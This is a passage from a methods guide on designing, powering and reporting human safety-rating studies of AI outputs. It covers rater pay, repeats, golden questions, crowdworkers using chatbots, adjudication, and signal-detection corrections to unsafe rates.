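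If z, the conversion used for d', replaces log-odds, the coefficients in the right-hand column measure the change in d', and those in the middle column measure the change in c with its sign reversed. With either conversion, the coefficients describe a typical rater on a typical item, so they tend to be a little larger than values calculated from pooled rates.

The last line of the model contains the random effects. Here u is the rater's readiness to flag, v is how well they tell unsafe items from safe ones, and w is the item's tendency to be flagged, whatever its label. Many analyses leave out v, which makes a change in sensitivity look more certain than it is. This matters because each rater belongs to only one pay group, so a few unusually good raters in the bonus group could produce a large β₆ by chance. The model also needs a random effect for each rater-item pair, because a rater's two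 answers to the same item are more alike than u and w imply.

### How many raters the study needs

Each comparison between two pay groups involves 200 raters judging 40 items each, which gives 8,000 ratings. They are worth less than 8,000 independent ratings because a rater who flags one item readily will tend to flag others readily too. The *within-rater correlation*, ρ, measures this similarity between one rater's answers to different items. Suppose it is 0.10 and 30% of answers are "unsafe". The smallest difference in flag rate that the study can reliably detect follows in four steps:

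1. The design effect, the factor by which the correlation increases the variance, is 1 + (40 − 1) × 0.10 = 4.9.
2. The 8,000 ratings are therefore worth 8,000 / 4.9, or about 1,633 independent ones, which is 816 in each group.
3. The standard error of the difference between the groups is √(2 × 0.30 × 0.70 / 816), or about 0.0227.
4. Multiplying by 2.80 gives 0.064, or about 6 percentage points. (The 2.80 is 1.96 for the usual .05 cut-off plus 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the true difference is that large.)

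A team that ignored the correlation would calculate 2.9 points and could easily believe its study was twice as precise as it is.

The smallest difference the safety study could detect depends heavily on ρ, which a pilot can estimate. Beck and colleagues planned their experiment on emissions figures using a design effect of 1.25, estimated from earlier annotations, and concluded that they needed at least 2,750 people. If that design effect applied to all ten of their tables, ρ would be about 0.03, and the safety study could detect a difference of 4.1 points. But people probably differ more in how they judge harm than in how they read a table, so ρ could be higher in the safety study. At ρ = 0.20, the smallest detectable difference would be 8.5 points.

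Recruiting more raters helps much more than giving each rater more items:

| Raters in two groups | Items each | Total ratings | Design effect | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 2.9 | 6.9 points |
| 200 | 40 | 8,000 | 4.9 | 6.4 points |
| 200 | 80 | 16,000 | 8.9 | 6.1 points |
| 400 | 20 | 8,000 | 2.9 | 4.9 points |

Increasing the number of items from 40 to 80 doubles the rating budget but gains only 0.3 points. Spreading the original 8,000 ratings over twice as many raters gains 1.5 points for roughly the same pay, but each rater then gives half as many ratings, which leaves less room for repeats and provides less data on long sessions.

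The flag rate is only a starting point because it can stay the same while sensitivity changes. The same steps give a detectable difference of 7.5 points in the hit rate for the 10 unsafe items and 5.1 points in the false-alarm rate for the 30 safe items.

These effects are large compared with those in the earlier pay experiments, where overall accuracy rose by at most about three points. If the true change in flag rate is three points, a two-group comparison needs about 900 raters, and a study with all three pay groups needs about 1,350. A team that can afford only 300 raters can rule out large effects of pay, but a null result would not be evidence that pay doesn't matter.

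Repetition is harder to study. The comparison uses all 300 raters but only their last eight answers, and it can detect only differences of 6.8 points or more. The familiarity effect found in experiments on moral judgement would lower the flag rate by only about two points, and detecting a drop that small would take around 3,500 raters.

Crossing pay with repetition lets researchers test the effects of both with the same raters. The least precise estimate is of how much the bonus changes the effect of repetition, because it compares four groups of 50 raters on eight answers each. At this size, the study could detect only a difference of about 17 points or more.

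### Unequal dropout and lost answers

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but people can leave for reasons connected with their pay. Suppose each group has 100 raters in the same mix as before, half of them right 85% of the time and half 65%. If 20 of the less accurate raters quit the flat-pay group and nobody quits the bonus group, average accuracy will be 77.5% with flat pay and 75% with the bonus. The bonus would then seem to reduce accuracy even if it had no effect on any rater's accuracy.

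Comparing the number of people assigned to each group with the number who finished will reveal unequal dropout. Everyone rates the six practice items before learning their pay, so those ratings show what kind of people left. A team should also keep the ratings that people gave before leaving. Shi and colleagues could not check for unequal dropout because they lacked complete counts of recruitment, withdrawals and rejections.

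Software can also remove more answers from one group than another. In one of Shi and colleagues' tasks, raters typed four true-or-false answers in a text box, and a program accepted only one way of numbering them. It silently dropped 25.8% of the ratings from people without AI help, but only 0.08% from a group with AI help whose form restricted what they could type. This difference accounted for most of the apparent advantage of that group's AI help. Shi and colleagues found the fault and recovered 1,376 of 11,043 ratings with a more tolerant program.

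They also found that on one fact-checking dataset, leftover data from an earlier phase had given the unassisted condition 7.26 ratings per question, compared with about 3.15 in the assisted conditions. They scored the most common answer to each question, which is right more often when more people rate it. If each rater is right 70% of the time on a two-way choice, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of seven 87%. The extra ratings reversed the apparent effect of the assistance until the researchers removed them.

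A pay experiment could make either mistake, for example by rejecting fast answers in the bonus group before paying out. The team should count how many ratings it receives in each group and how many remain after cleaning.

### Golden questions and chatbots

If raters can tell which questions are golden, the bonus group will do better on those than on other items of the same type, while the flat-pay groups will not. If raters leak the golden questions to each other, those who start later in the week will do better on these questions but no better on the rest.

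The software can prevent most of this by choosing golden questions at random from the middle set, separately for each rater, so that there is no fixed list to share. Because the choice is random, any gap within the bonus group between golden and ordinary items of the same true status must come from chance or from raters recognizing the golden items.

Chatbots pose a different problem because they could raise scores on every item. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with 712,930 submissions the same people made on Prolific. About 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 1.0% of submissions involved it. Of those submissions, 52.6% included help with ratings, multiple-choice questions or other bounded answers, so raters could use ChatGPT even on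 a task with only two buttons.

The 1% figure may be too low, because most of these workers also used other AI services that the researchers didn't observe. But if a chatbot gets 95% of the items right and raters alone get 82%, using it for 1% of answers would raise accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points. The gain would be 1.3 points at 10% of answers.

The rate can be much higher elsewhere. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for signs of chatbot use, such as pasted text, among 250 people taking short surveys in 2025. They estimated that under 10% of participants on Prolific used a chatbot, compared with over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older crowdwork site. Their surveys asked for written answers, which make pasting more likely, and they could not confirm any case with certainty. Even so, the choice of platform could affect the results of a pay experiment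 more than the pay does.

Chatbot use can bias the comparison between pay groups only if the groups differ in how much they use chatbots, and there is some reason to expect that they will. Sehgal and colleagues found that better-paid submissions were more likely to involve ChatGPT, after allowing for how long the work took and how much each person used ChatGPT. Better-paid studies may also set harder tasks, so this doesn't show that pay was the cause. The trial by Kuruvila and colleagues should provide better evidence because it randomises pay.

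Chance can also produce a difference between groups, because a few people make most of the assisted submissions. In the data from Sehgal and colleagues, 5% of workers made 64% of them. If 200 raters include ten such people, random assignment to two groups will put eight or more of the ten in the same group about one time in nine.

Asking raters whether they used AI is a weak check. When Sehgal and colleagues surveyed a separate sample of 2,500 Prolific workers, only about one in eight admitted ever using AI on a study, although 63% used ChatGPT weekly. Recording whether raters copy the item text or leave the page is more informative, but it won't detect a rater who uses AI on a phone.

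A better way to detect chatbot use is to check the raters' answers on items that chatbots get wrong. Before the study, the team can run the items through several popular chatbots and include a few that all of them get wrong. If the bonus group does better than the flat-pay groups overall but worse on those items, some raters are probably passing on a chatbot's answers. A few items can reveal widespread chatbot use, but not use by only two or three people.

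### Ceilings and noticed repeats

Pay can't improve answers that are already right. If raters catch 95% of unsafe items, about 60% of them will catch all ten in a set and have no room to improve. At 75%, only about 6% will. Many perfect scores in the flat-pay group indicate a *ceiling effect*, and finding no difference between pay groups is then weak evidence about the effect of pay. A pilot can identify planted faults that nearly everyone finds, so the team can replace them with harder ones.

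Raters who notice a repeat may copy their first answer, which would hide any effect of repetition. In the bonus group, they may also think the repeat is a test and try harder on it, which would look as if pay had changed the effect of repetition. Some raters will probably notice, because eight of the 40 positions (20%) are repeats, compared with the 5–8% recommended for routine checks.

Very fast second answers are one sign that raters noticed a repeat. The team can also ask all raters at the end whether they saw any item twice, including the half who were shown no repeats. If 30% of raters with repeats and 20% of those without them answer "yes", most of those answers are false memories or guesses. The share who noticed a repeat is then about (0.30 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 12.5%.

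### Testing too many outcomes

Testing three comparisons on each of five outcomes (threshold, sensitivity, accuracy, time per item and dropout) takes 15 tests. If no effect were real, 15 independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one significant result 54% of the time. A report that gives only one or two significant results, without stating how many tests the team ran, may obscure this problem.

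Xu and Malkin used the Šidák correction, which replaces each p-value with the chance that the smallest of m independent p-values would be at least that low:

adjusted p = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

Correcting for 15 tests raises a p-value of .01 to .14. A correction this strong would hide many real effects, so it is better to name one or two main tests before collecting data. In this study they could be β₃ and β₆, the effects of the bonus on threshold and sensitivity when expected pay is the same. With two tests, each needs a p-value below about .025, which raises the detectable difference in flag rate from 6.4 to 7.0 points. The team can still report the other 13 tests as exploratory and repeat any promising one with new raters.

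## Setting up and reporting a rating protocol

Most teams need usable safety labels but have no budget for an experiment on their own raters. They still have to decide how many people should judge each item, whether anyone should judge it twice, how to settle disagreements and how much to pay raters.

### What four recent studies did

Four papers from 2026 show some of the range. *GrandGuard*, the study of chatbot safety for elderly users, recruited 60 people from Prolific to check its labels and collected 20 ratings for each of 200 items. Each person earned £9 for about an hour, which works out at 13.5 pence a rating, or £2.70 an item.

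Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *MASCOT*, tested a system in which several AI characters offer emotional support together. They paid the 40 raters in their first study an estimated $12 an hour. In a second study, 20 people compared the system's conversations with those of a simpler one and scored them for helpfulness, emotional appropriateness and perceived safety.

The other two papers each relied on two people. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checked an automated judge by having annotators judge records of AI agents carrying out long computer tasks. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026) used human scores to study a controller that decides whether a language model should help, ask for more information or refuse.

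| Study | What people judged | Ratings per item | Treatment of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GrandGuard* | 100 prompts and 100 replies | 20 | Majority vote |
| Wang and colleagues, second study | 100 pairs of conversations | 2 | Two sets of ratings, reported separately |
| Chen and colleagues | 216 agent records | 2 | Six disputed records left out |
| Li and Shen | Responses from a small language model | 2 | One composite score per response |

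Neither Prolific study could have included repeat trials. In *GrandGuard*, 60 people each labelled 66 or 67 items, which is just enough for 20 different people to judge each item once. In the second MASCOT study, 20 people each made ten comparisons, which is exactly enough for two ratings per pair.

The MASCOT results show how a clear average can hide poor agreement. Raters preferred the new system in 151 of 200 judgements, and both raters preferred it in 57 of the 100 pairs. They must therefore have split on 37 pairs and both preferred the simpler system in 6, so they agreed on 63%. Two people who each chose the new system 75.5% of the time, regardless of the conversation, would also agree on about 63%, so kappa is about 0. The results are good evidence that people prefer the new system on average, but we can't tell from them in which conversations it did better.

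Because Wang and colleagues reported the two sets of ratings separately, readers can also see how much some scores varied between them. On a five-point scale, the new system scored 0.56 points higher on helpfulness in one set and 0.08 points lower in the other. It scored 0.08 and 0.36 points higher on perceived safety, but neither of these safety differences was significant.

Chen and colleagues left out the six records on which their two annotators disagreed, which made little difference. The automated judge matched the annotators on 202 of the 210 records they agreed on (96.2%), and including the disputed six would have put the figure between 93.5% and 96.3%. But if the annotators had disagreed on a fifth of the records, leaving those out would have removed many of the hardest cases and made the judge look better than it was.

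Rating errors can also create false differences. Li and Shen compare their controller with an ideal one that always picks the strategy with the best score. The best of several scores is usually best partly by luck. Li and Shen acknowledge this and limit their claims to the recorded scores. Suppose three strategies were equally good and each score, on a scale from 0 to 1, had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest-scoring strategy would then seem about 0.085 better than it was. The reported gaps between the two controllers range from 0.035 to 0.117, so the size of the raters' errors matters.

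### More items or more raters

With a fixed number of ratings, a study can cover more items or have more raters judge each item. *Forest vs Tree*, a Google study summarised by Korn and Welty (2026) in *Building better AI benchmarks*, examined this choice by simulation. The researchers built a simulator from real ratings of toxic comments, offensive texts, job-related tweets and the DICES conversations. It compares two models of different quality and tests whether the difference is detectable in human ratings at p < .05. They varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500.

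The best split between items and raters depended on what the researchers measured. When they scored how well a model matched the majority vote, extra items helped more than extra raters. Capturing the full range of opinion required more raters, often over ten per item. Korn and Welty conclude that the usual one to five raters per item is often too few, but that around 1,000 ratings can be enough if the team splits them well. Even a larger budget can produce unreliable conclusions if the split is poor.

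Their warning about small panels therefore applies to some safety studies more than others. Suppose a team can afford about 1,000 ratings, 10% of outputs are unsafe, and every rater has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20, with independent errors:

| Items | Raters per item | Standard error of the flag rate | Majority labels that are right | Items the majority calls unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
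| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 points | 80% | 26% |
| 200 | 5 | 1.8 points | 94% | 15% |
| 91 | 11 | 2.3 points | 99% | 11% |

A team that only wants the average flag rate should use one rater per output, because rating a new output improves the estimate more than rating an old one again. A team that needs a correct label for each output, perhaps to train a model or test an automated judge, should use more raters per output and accept fewer outputs.

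Differences in panel size can mislead anyone comparing studies, as the last column shows. The average rater flags 26% of items in every row, but the share that the majority calls unsafe drops to 11% as the panel grows, because more votes remove more false alarms. A model tested with eleven raters per item could look less than half as unsafe as the same model tested with one.

### Four raters once or two raters twice

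The team could also spend some of its budget on asking the same people again. Take one item that raters score from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). A rater's score differs from the pool's long-run average partly because that rater consistently sees the item differently, which in this example has a variance of 0.04. Momentary lapses and changes of mind add a variance of 0.06. If R raters each answer k times, the variance of their average is

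0.04 / R + 0.06 / (R × k)

Four ratings can then give two different results:

- four raters once: 0.04/4 + 0.06/4 = 0.025
- two raters twice: 0.04/2 + 0.06/4 = 0.035

Asking four raters once each and asking two raters twice each average out momentary error equally well, but the second plan includes only two people's views of the item. To match four single ratings, a team would need an average of 2.8 raters answering twice, or 5.6 ratings per item.

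With these variances, repeats are a better buy than adding raters only if a second answer costs less than about 43% of a first one. If an agent's log takes ten minutes to read and ten seconds to judge, a second answer without rereading would cost little, but the rater would probably repeat the first answer from memory, so it would add little information. The case for repeats is stronger when a team can find only two qualified raters. Asking both of them twice lowers the variance from 0.05 to 0.035.

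As with a majority vote, errors that the whole pool shares remain under both plans.

### When repeats are worth the cost

Without repeats, a team can't tell how much of the variance is momentary. For yes-or-no answers, the momentary variance is half the share of answers that raters change on a second showing, and the total variance is half the share of items on which two raters differ. If raters change 12% of their own answers and differ from one another on 20% of items, the momentary variance is 0.06 and the total is 0.10, so lasting differences between raters account for the remaining 0.04. A team can get these figures from a pilot, choose its number of raters, and then stop paying for repeats for this purpose.

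Detecting drift requires repeats throughout a study. Two hundred repeats with a 12% change rate produce 24 changed answers. Under McNemar's test, the shift is significant only if at least 18 of them go in the same direction, which changes the flag rate by at least six percentage points. A team that needs to detect smaller shifts has to pay for more repeats. A team that rates for only a day or two might spend the money better on golden questions, which also show whether the raters' sensitivity has changed.

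Repeating trials can also help settle borderline items, where a rater's first answer is close to random. If the team repeats only borderline items, it pays for second answers only where they are likely to make a difference, though it could also settle these items in other ways.

### Second looks, adjudication and experts

The table below compares six designs for 1,000 items, of which 100 are unsafe. Ordinary raters again have a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20, and cost $0.50 a rating. Experts have rates of 0.95 and 0.05 and cost $5 a rating.

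| Design | Cost | Unsafe items caught | Safe items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater per item | $500 | 80 | 180 |
| One rater, who looks again at 277 close calls | $639 | 83 | 152 |
| Two raters, with a third for 320 disagreements | $1,160 | 90 | 94 |
| Five raters and a majority vote | $2,500 | 94 | 52 |
| Two raters, with an expert for 320 disagreements | $2,600 | 94 | 50 |
| An expert for every item | $5,000 | 95 | 45 |

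These figures assume that all unsafe items are equally hard to recognise, and that the same is true among safe items. Real borderline items tend to be hard for everyone, including experts, so the later designs would gain less in practice.

**Having raters judge close calls a second time** is the cheapest improvement. In the table, a close call is an item whose apparent harm falls within half a standard deviation of the rater's threshold. Raters get 60% of these right the first time. They get about 72% right the second time, if lasting and momentary errors are in the same 40:60 proportion as before and the second answer replaces the first. A team can find close calls by asking raters how confident they are.

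Choosing items for review by the answer they received is risky. If the team rechecks only flagged items and drops any flag that a second, independent rater doesn't confirm, it raises the threshold for calling an item unsafe, just as requiring two "unsafe" answers from one rater does. Wrongly flagged items fall from 180 to 36, but unsafe items caught also fall from 80 to 64. Raters who know they are taking a second look may also assume the team disliked their first answer and change it.

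**Independent ratings followed by adjudication** cost more but correct more mistakes. If the adjudicator is another ordinary rater who can't see the earlier answers, the result is the same as a majority vote among three raters. Adjudication takes 2,320 ratings instead of 3,000, because a third rating is needed only when the first two differ. An adjudicator who sees the earlier answers may favour the more confident rater or the better-argued comment.

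One adjudicator's threshold can also affect the whole study. With the neutral adjudicator in the table, 18.3% of items end up labelled unsafe. An adjudicator who flags more readily, with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.34, would raise that to 22.7% with no change in the other raters. Dividing the disputed items at random among several adjudicators reduces the influence of any one of them.

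Adjudication doesn't correct mistakes that the first judges share. For the benchmark labels in *GrandGuard*, two language models judged each reply. They agreed on 82% of replies, and three researchers decided the rest. A reply that both models got wrong would have kept its wrong label. The separate check with 20 crowdworkers per item offers some reassurance, since their majority vote matched the benchmark's labels for replies with a kappa of 0.81.

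A similar problem arises if a team tests an automated judge against labels that the judge helped determine. Suppose a rater and the judge are each right on 80% of items, and a second rater decides the label when they disagree. The judge will match 84% of the final labels, four points more than its true accuracy, because nobody reviews the items that the judge and the first rater both got wrong.

**Escalation to experts**, in which an expert judges only the items that the first two raters disagree on, catches almost as many unsafe items as having experts judge everything, for about half the money. Five ordinary raters do as well for slightly less, provided their errors are independent. Experts are worth the extra cost when ordinary raters all lack the same knowledge, such as whether two medicines are dangerous together. But the first two raters may then both call an unsafe reply safe, so no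 expert sees it. In the example, 40 of the 680 items on which the raters agree have the wrong label. Also sending experts a random tenth of the agreed items would find about four of these and give an estimate of how common such mistakes are.

Experts may also apply a different standard. In DICES the in-house expert flagged many conversations that the majority of the crowd had passed, so sending disputed items to that expert would have held them to a stricter standard than the rest. If a team wants the expert standard, it should train ordinary raters in it first. Whichever design it chooses, it should keep the original ratings and report the unsafe rate before and after any review.

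### Choosing and documenting pay

Kaur and colleagues propose a procedure with five steps, the *Incentive-Tuning Framework*, for studies of people making decisions with AI help. It carries over to safety rating with little change:

1. Decide what the pay is for, such as fair compensation, careful reading or accurate answers.
2. Set the base pay from the time, difficulty and expertise involved, using a pilot.
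3. Decide whether a bonus would help, and if so its size, what it rewards and how performance translates into money.
4. Ask raters afterwards whether the pay seemed fair and whether it affected how they worked.
5. Consider how the pay may have influenced the results, and report it.

The first step rules out many bonuses. Kaur and colleagues apply the framework to an earlier study in which people judged the harm done by wrong decisions about hate speech. That study paid £9 an hour with no bonus, because its researchers wanted people's own views rather than correct answers. Kaur and colleagues suggest adding a small bonus for passing a comprehension check on the instructions, which would reward careful reading without steering raters towards particular judgements of harm. They also considered penalties for wrong answers, since the subject was serious, but rejected them for the same reason.

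A safety team that wants to know what people find harmful could do the same. But bonuses achieved little in earlier experiments, so flat pay with hidden golden questions is a sensible default, whether raters give their own views or apply a policy. The money saved on bonuses can pay for more ratings.

The framework comes from a review of common practice and its authors' judgement, and its two case studies redesign pay without collecting new ratings, so it is more useful as a list of decisions to make than as evidence that one pay scheme works better than another. The review does show that such a list is needed. Most of the 97 papers gave no reason for the amount they paid, eight didn't mention pay at all, and only five discussed what they had told participants about it. In one study, researchers told people that at least the top half would earn a $2 bonus for thorough work and then paid it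 to everyone, so a reader who knew only the final payments would have misunderstood the incentive.

Kaur and colleagues call fair pay an ethical obligation, so a team can't justify low pay by citing experiments in which higher pay didn't improve accuracy. The base pay should be fair on its own, because some raters won't earn the bonus.

An average hourly rate can hide unfair pay for slower raters. A flat $24 for a session that should take 90 minutes is $16 an hour, but a rater who needs 150 minutes earns $9.60 an hour. Some of the slowest raters will be the most careful readers. A team can set a minimum hourly rate and top up anyone who falls below it, up to a limit on paid time. It should also pay for practice items, breaks, and the time worked by anyone who stops because the material upsets them.

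### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to judge whether the raters, the pay or the procedure could have moved the results:

- **Items:** where they came from, how the team selected them, roughly what share it expected to be unsafe, and whether raters saw different models' outputs mixed together.
- **Raters:** how many took part, how the team recruited and trained them, when they worked, and how many items each judged in a session.
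- **Pay:** the base pay, any bonus rule, exactly what raters knew about both, and the mean, median and lowest hourly earnings.
- **Questions:** the full instructions and answer options, and how the analysis treated "unsure".
- **Reference labels:** who set them, and whether they did so before rating began.
- **Combining answers:** the number of ratings per item, the voting rule, who settled disagreements, what they could see and how many labels they changed.
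- **Repeats:** how many there were, the gap between showings, how many answers changed and in which direction.
- **Golden questions:** the number of hits, misses, false alarms and correct "safe" answers, so that readers can calculate d' and c.
- **Exclusions:** how many raters and ratings the team removed, under which rule, and which items the final percentage leaves out.

Where privacy allows, the team should also release each individual rating with an anonymous rater number and its position in the session.

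Instructions belong on the list because a single sentence can change how readily raters flag a prompt. *GrandGuard* prints its instructions in full, including the advice that unsure raters should consider whether a prompt "could plausibly lead to harm". That wording encourages raters to flag doubtful prompts, which suits a study of vulnerable users, but the resulting flag rates aren't comparable with those from a study that told raters to flag only clear breaches.

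Exclusions also matter. Chen and colleagues' safe rate, for example, leaves out runs that failed for technical reasons before the agent did anything unsafe. If an agent completes 40 runs safely and 40 unsafely, and another 20 fail this way, its safe rate is 50%, although only 40% of all runs ended safely. Either figure can be useful if the reader knows which one it is.

Here is a methods paragraph for an invented study that follows the list:

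> Sixty Prolific raters in the United States judged 600 outputs from one model between 3 and 7 August. The outputs were a random sample of replies to ordinary users. Three different people rated each output "safe" or "unsafe" under the written policy in the appendix, which also contains the rating form. After six practice items, each rater saw 42 items in a different random order: 30 new outputs, eight golden questions (four safe and four unsafe) and four hidden repeats, each at least 20 items after its first showing. Two policy staff had agreed on the golden labels in July. Every rater earned a flat $24 with no bonus, plus a top-up if that came to less than $15 an hour. The median session took 84 minutes, for a median rate of $17.14 an hour. Four people withdrew and were replaced; they were paid for their time, and the analysis excludes their ratings. On the 240 repeats, raters kept 211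 answers, changed 17 to "unsafe" and changed 12 to "safe". On the golden questions, they flagged 158 of 240 unsafe items and 24 of 240 safe ones.

The checks take up 12 of each rater's 42 positions, more than a quarter. The team could have used those positions to collect one more rating for every output, but it needed the checks to interpret the result below.

### Qualifying the unsafe rate

Suppose the raters in the invented study flagged 20% of the outputs, and that a study of the previous model a year earlier found 26%. The obvious headline is that the new model is safer. The golden questions suggest otherwise:

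| | Previous model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 26% | 20% |
| Hit rate on golden questions | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| False-alarm rate on golden questions | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Sensitivity d' | 1.68 | 1.69 |
| Threshold c | 0.00 | +0.43 |
| Estimated share of unsafe outputs | 10% | 18% |

The raters were equally skilled in both years but became slower to flag. The estimates in the last row allow for this. If π is the true share of unsafe outputs, the flag rate is πH + (1 − π)F, which rearranges to

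π = (flag rate − F) / (H − F)

For the new model, that is (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.66 − 0.10), or 18%. For the previous one, it is (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or 10%. The flag rate fell from 26% to 20%, but the estimated share of unsafe outputs nearly doubled.

The team shouldn't announce that the new model is more dangerous, though. With 240 golden answers of each kind per study, the margin of error on each estimate would be eight or nine percentage points if the answers were independent, and it is wider because answers from the same rater tend to be similar. The formula also assumes that raters do as well on ordinary outputs as on golden questions. Golden questions are usually easier, so on ordinary outputs the hit rate is probably lower and the false-alarm rate probably higher.

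An accurate summary would be: "Raters flagged 20% of the new model's outputs, compared with 26% for the previous model a year ago. Raters in the new study were also slower to flag golden questions, so the lower figure isn't evidence that the model is safer. After correction for this, the estimated shares of unsafe outputs are 18% and 10%, a difference within the margin of error." Settling which model is safer would require raters to judge a shuffled batch of outputs from both.
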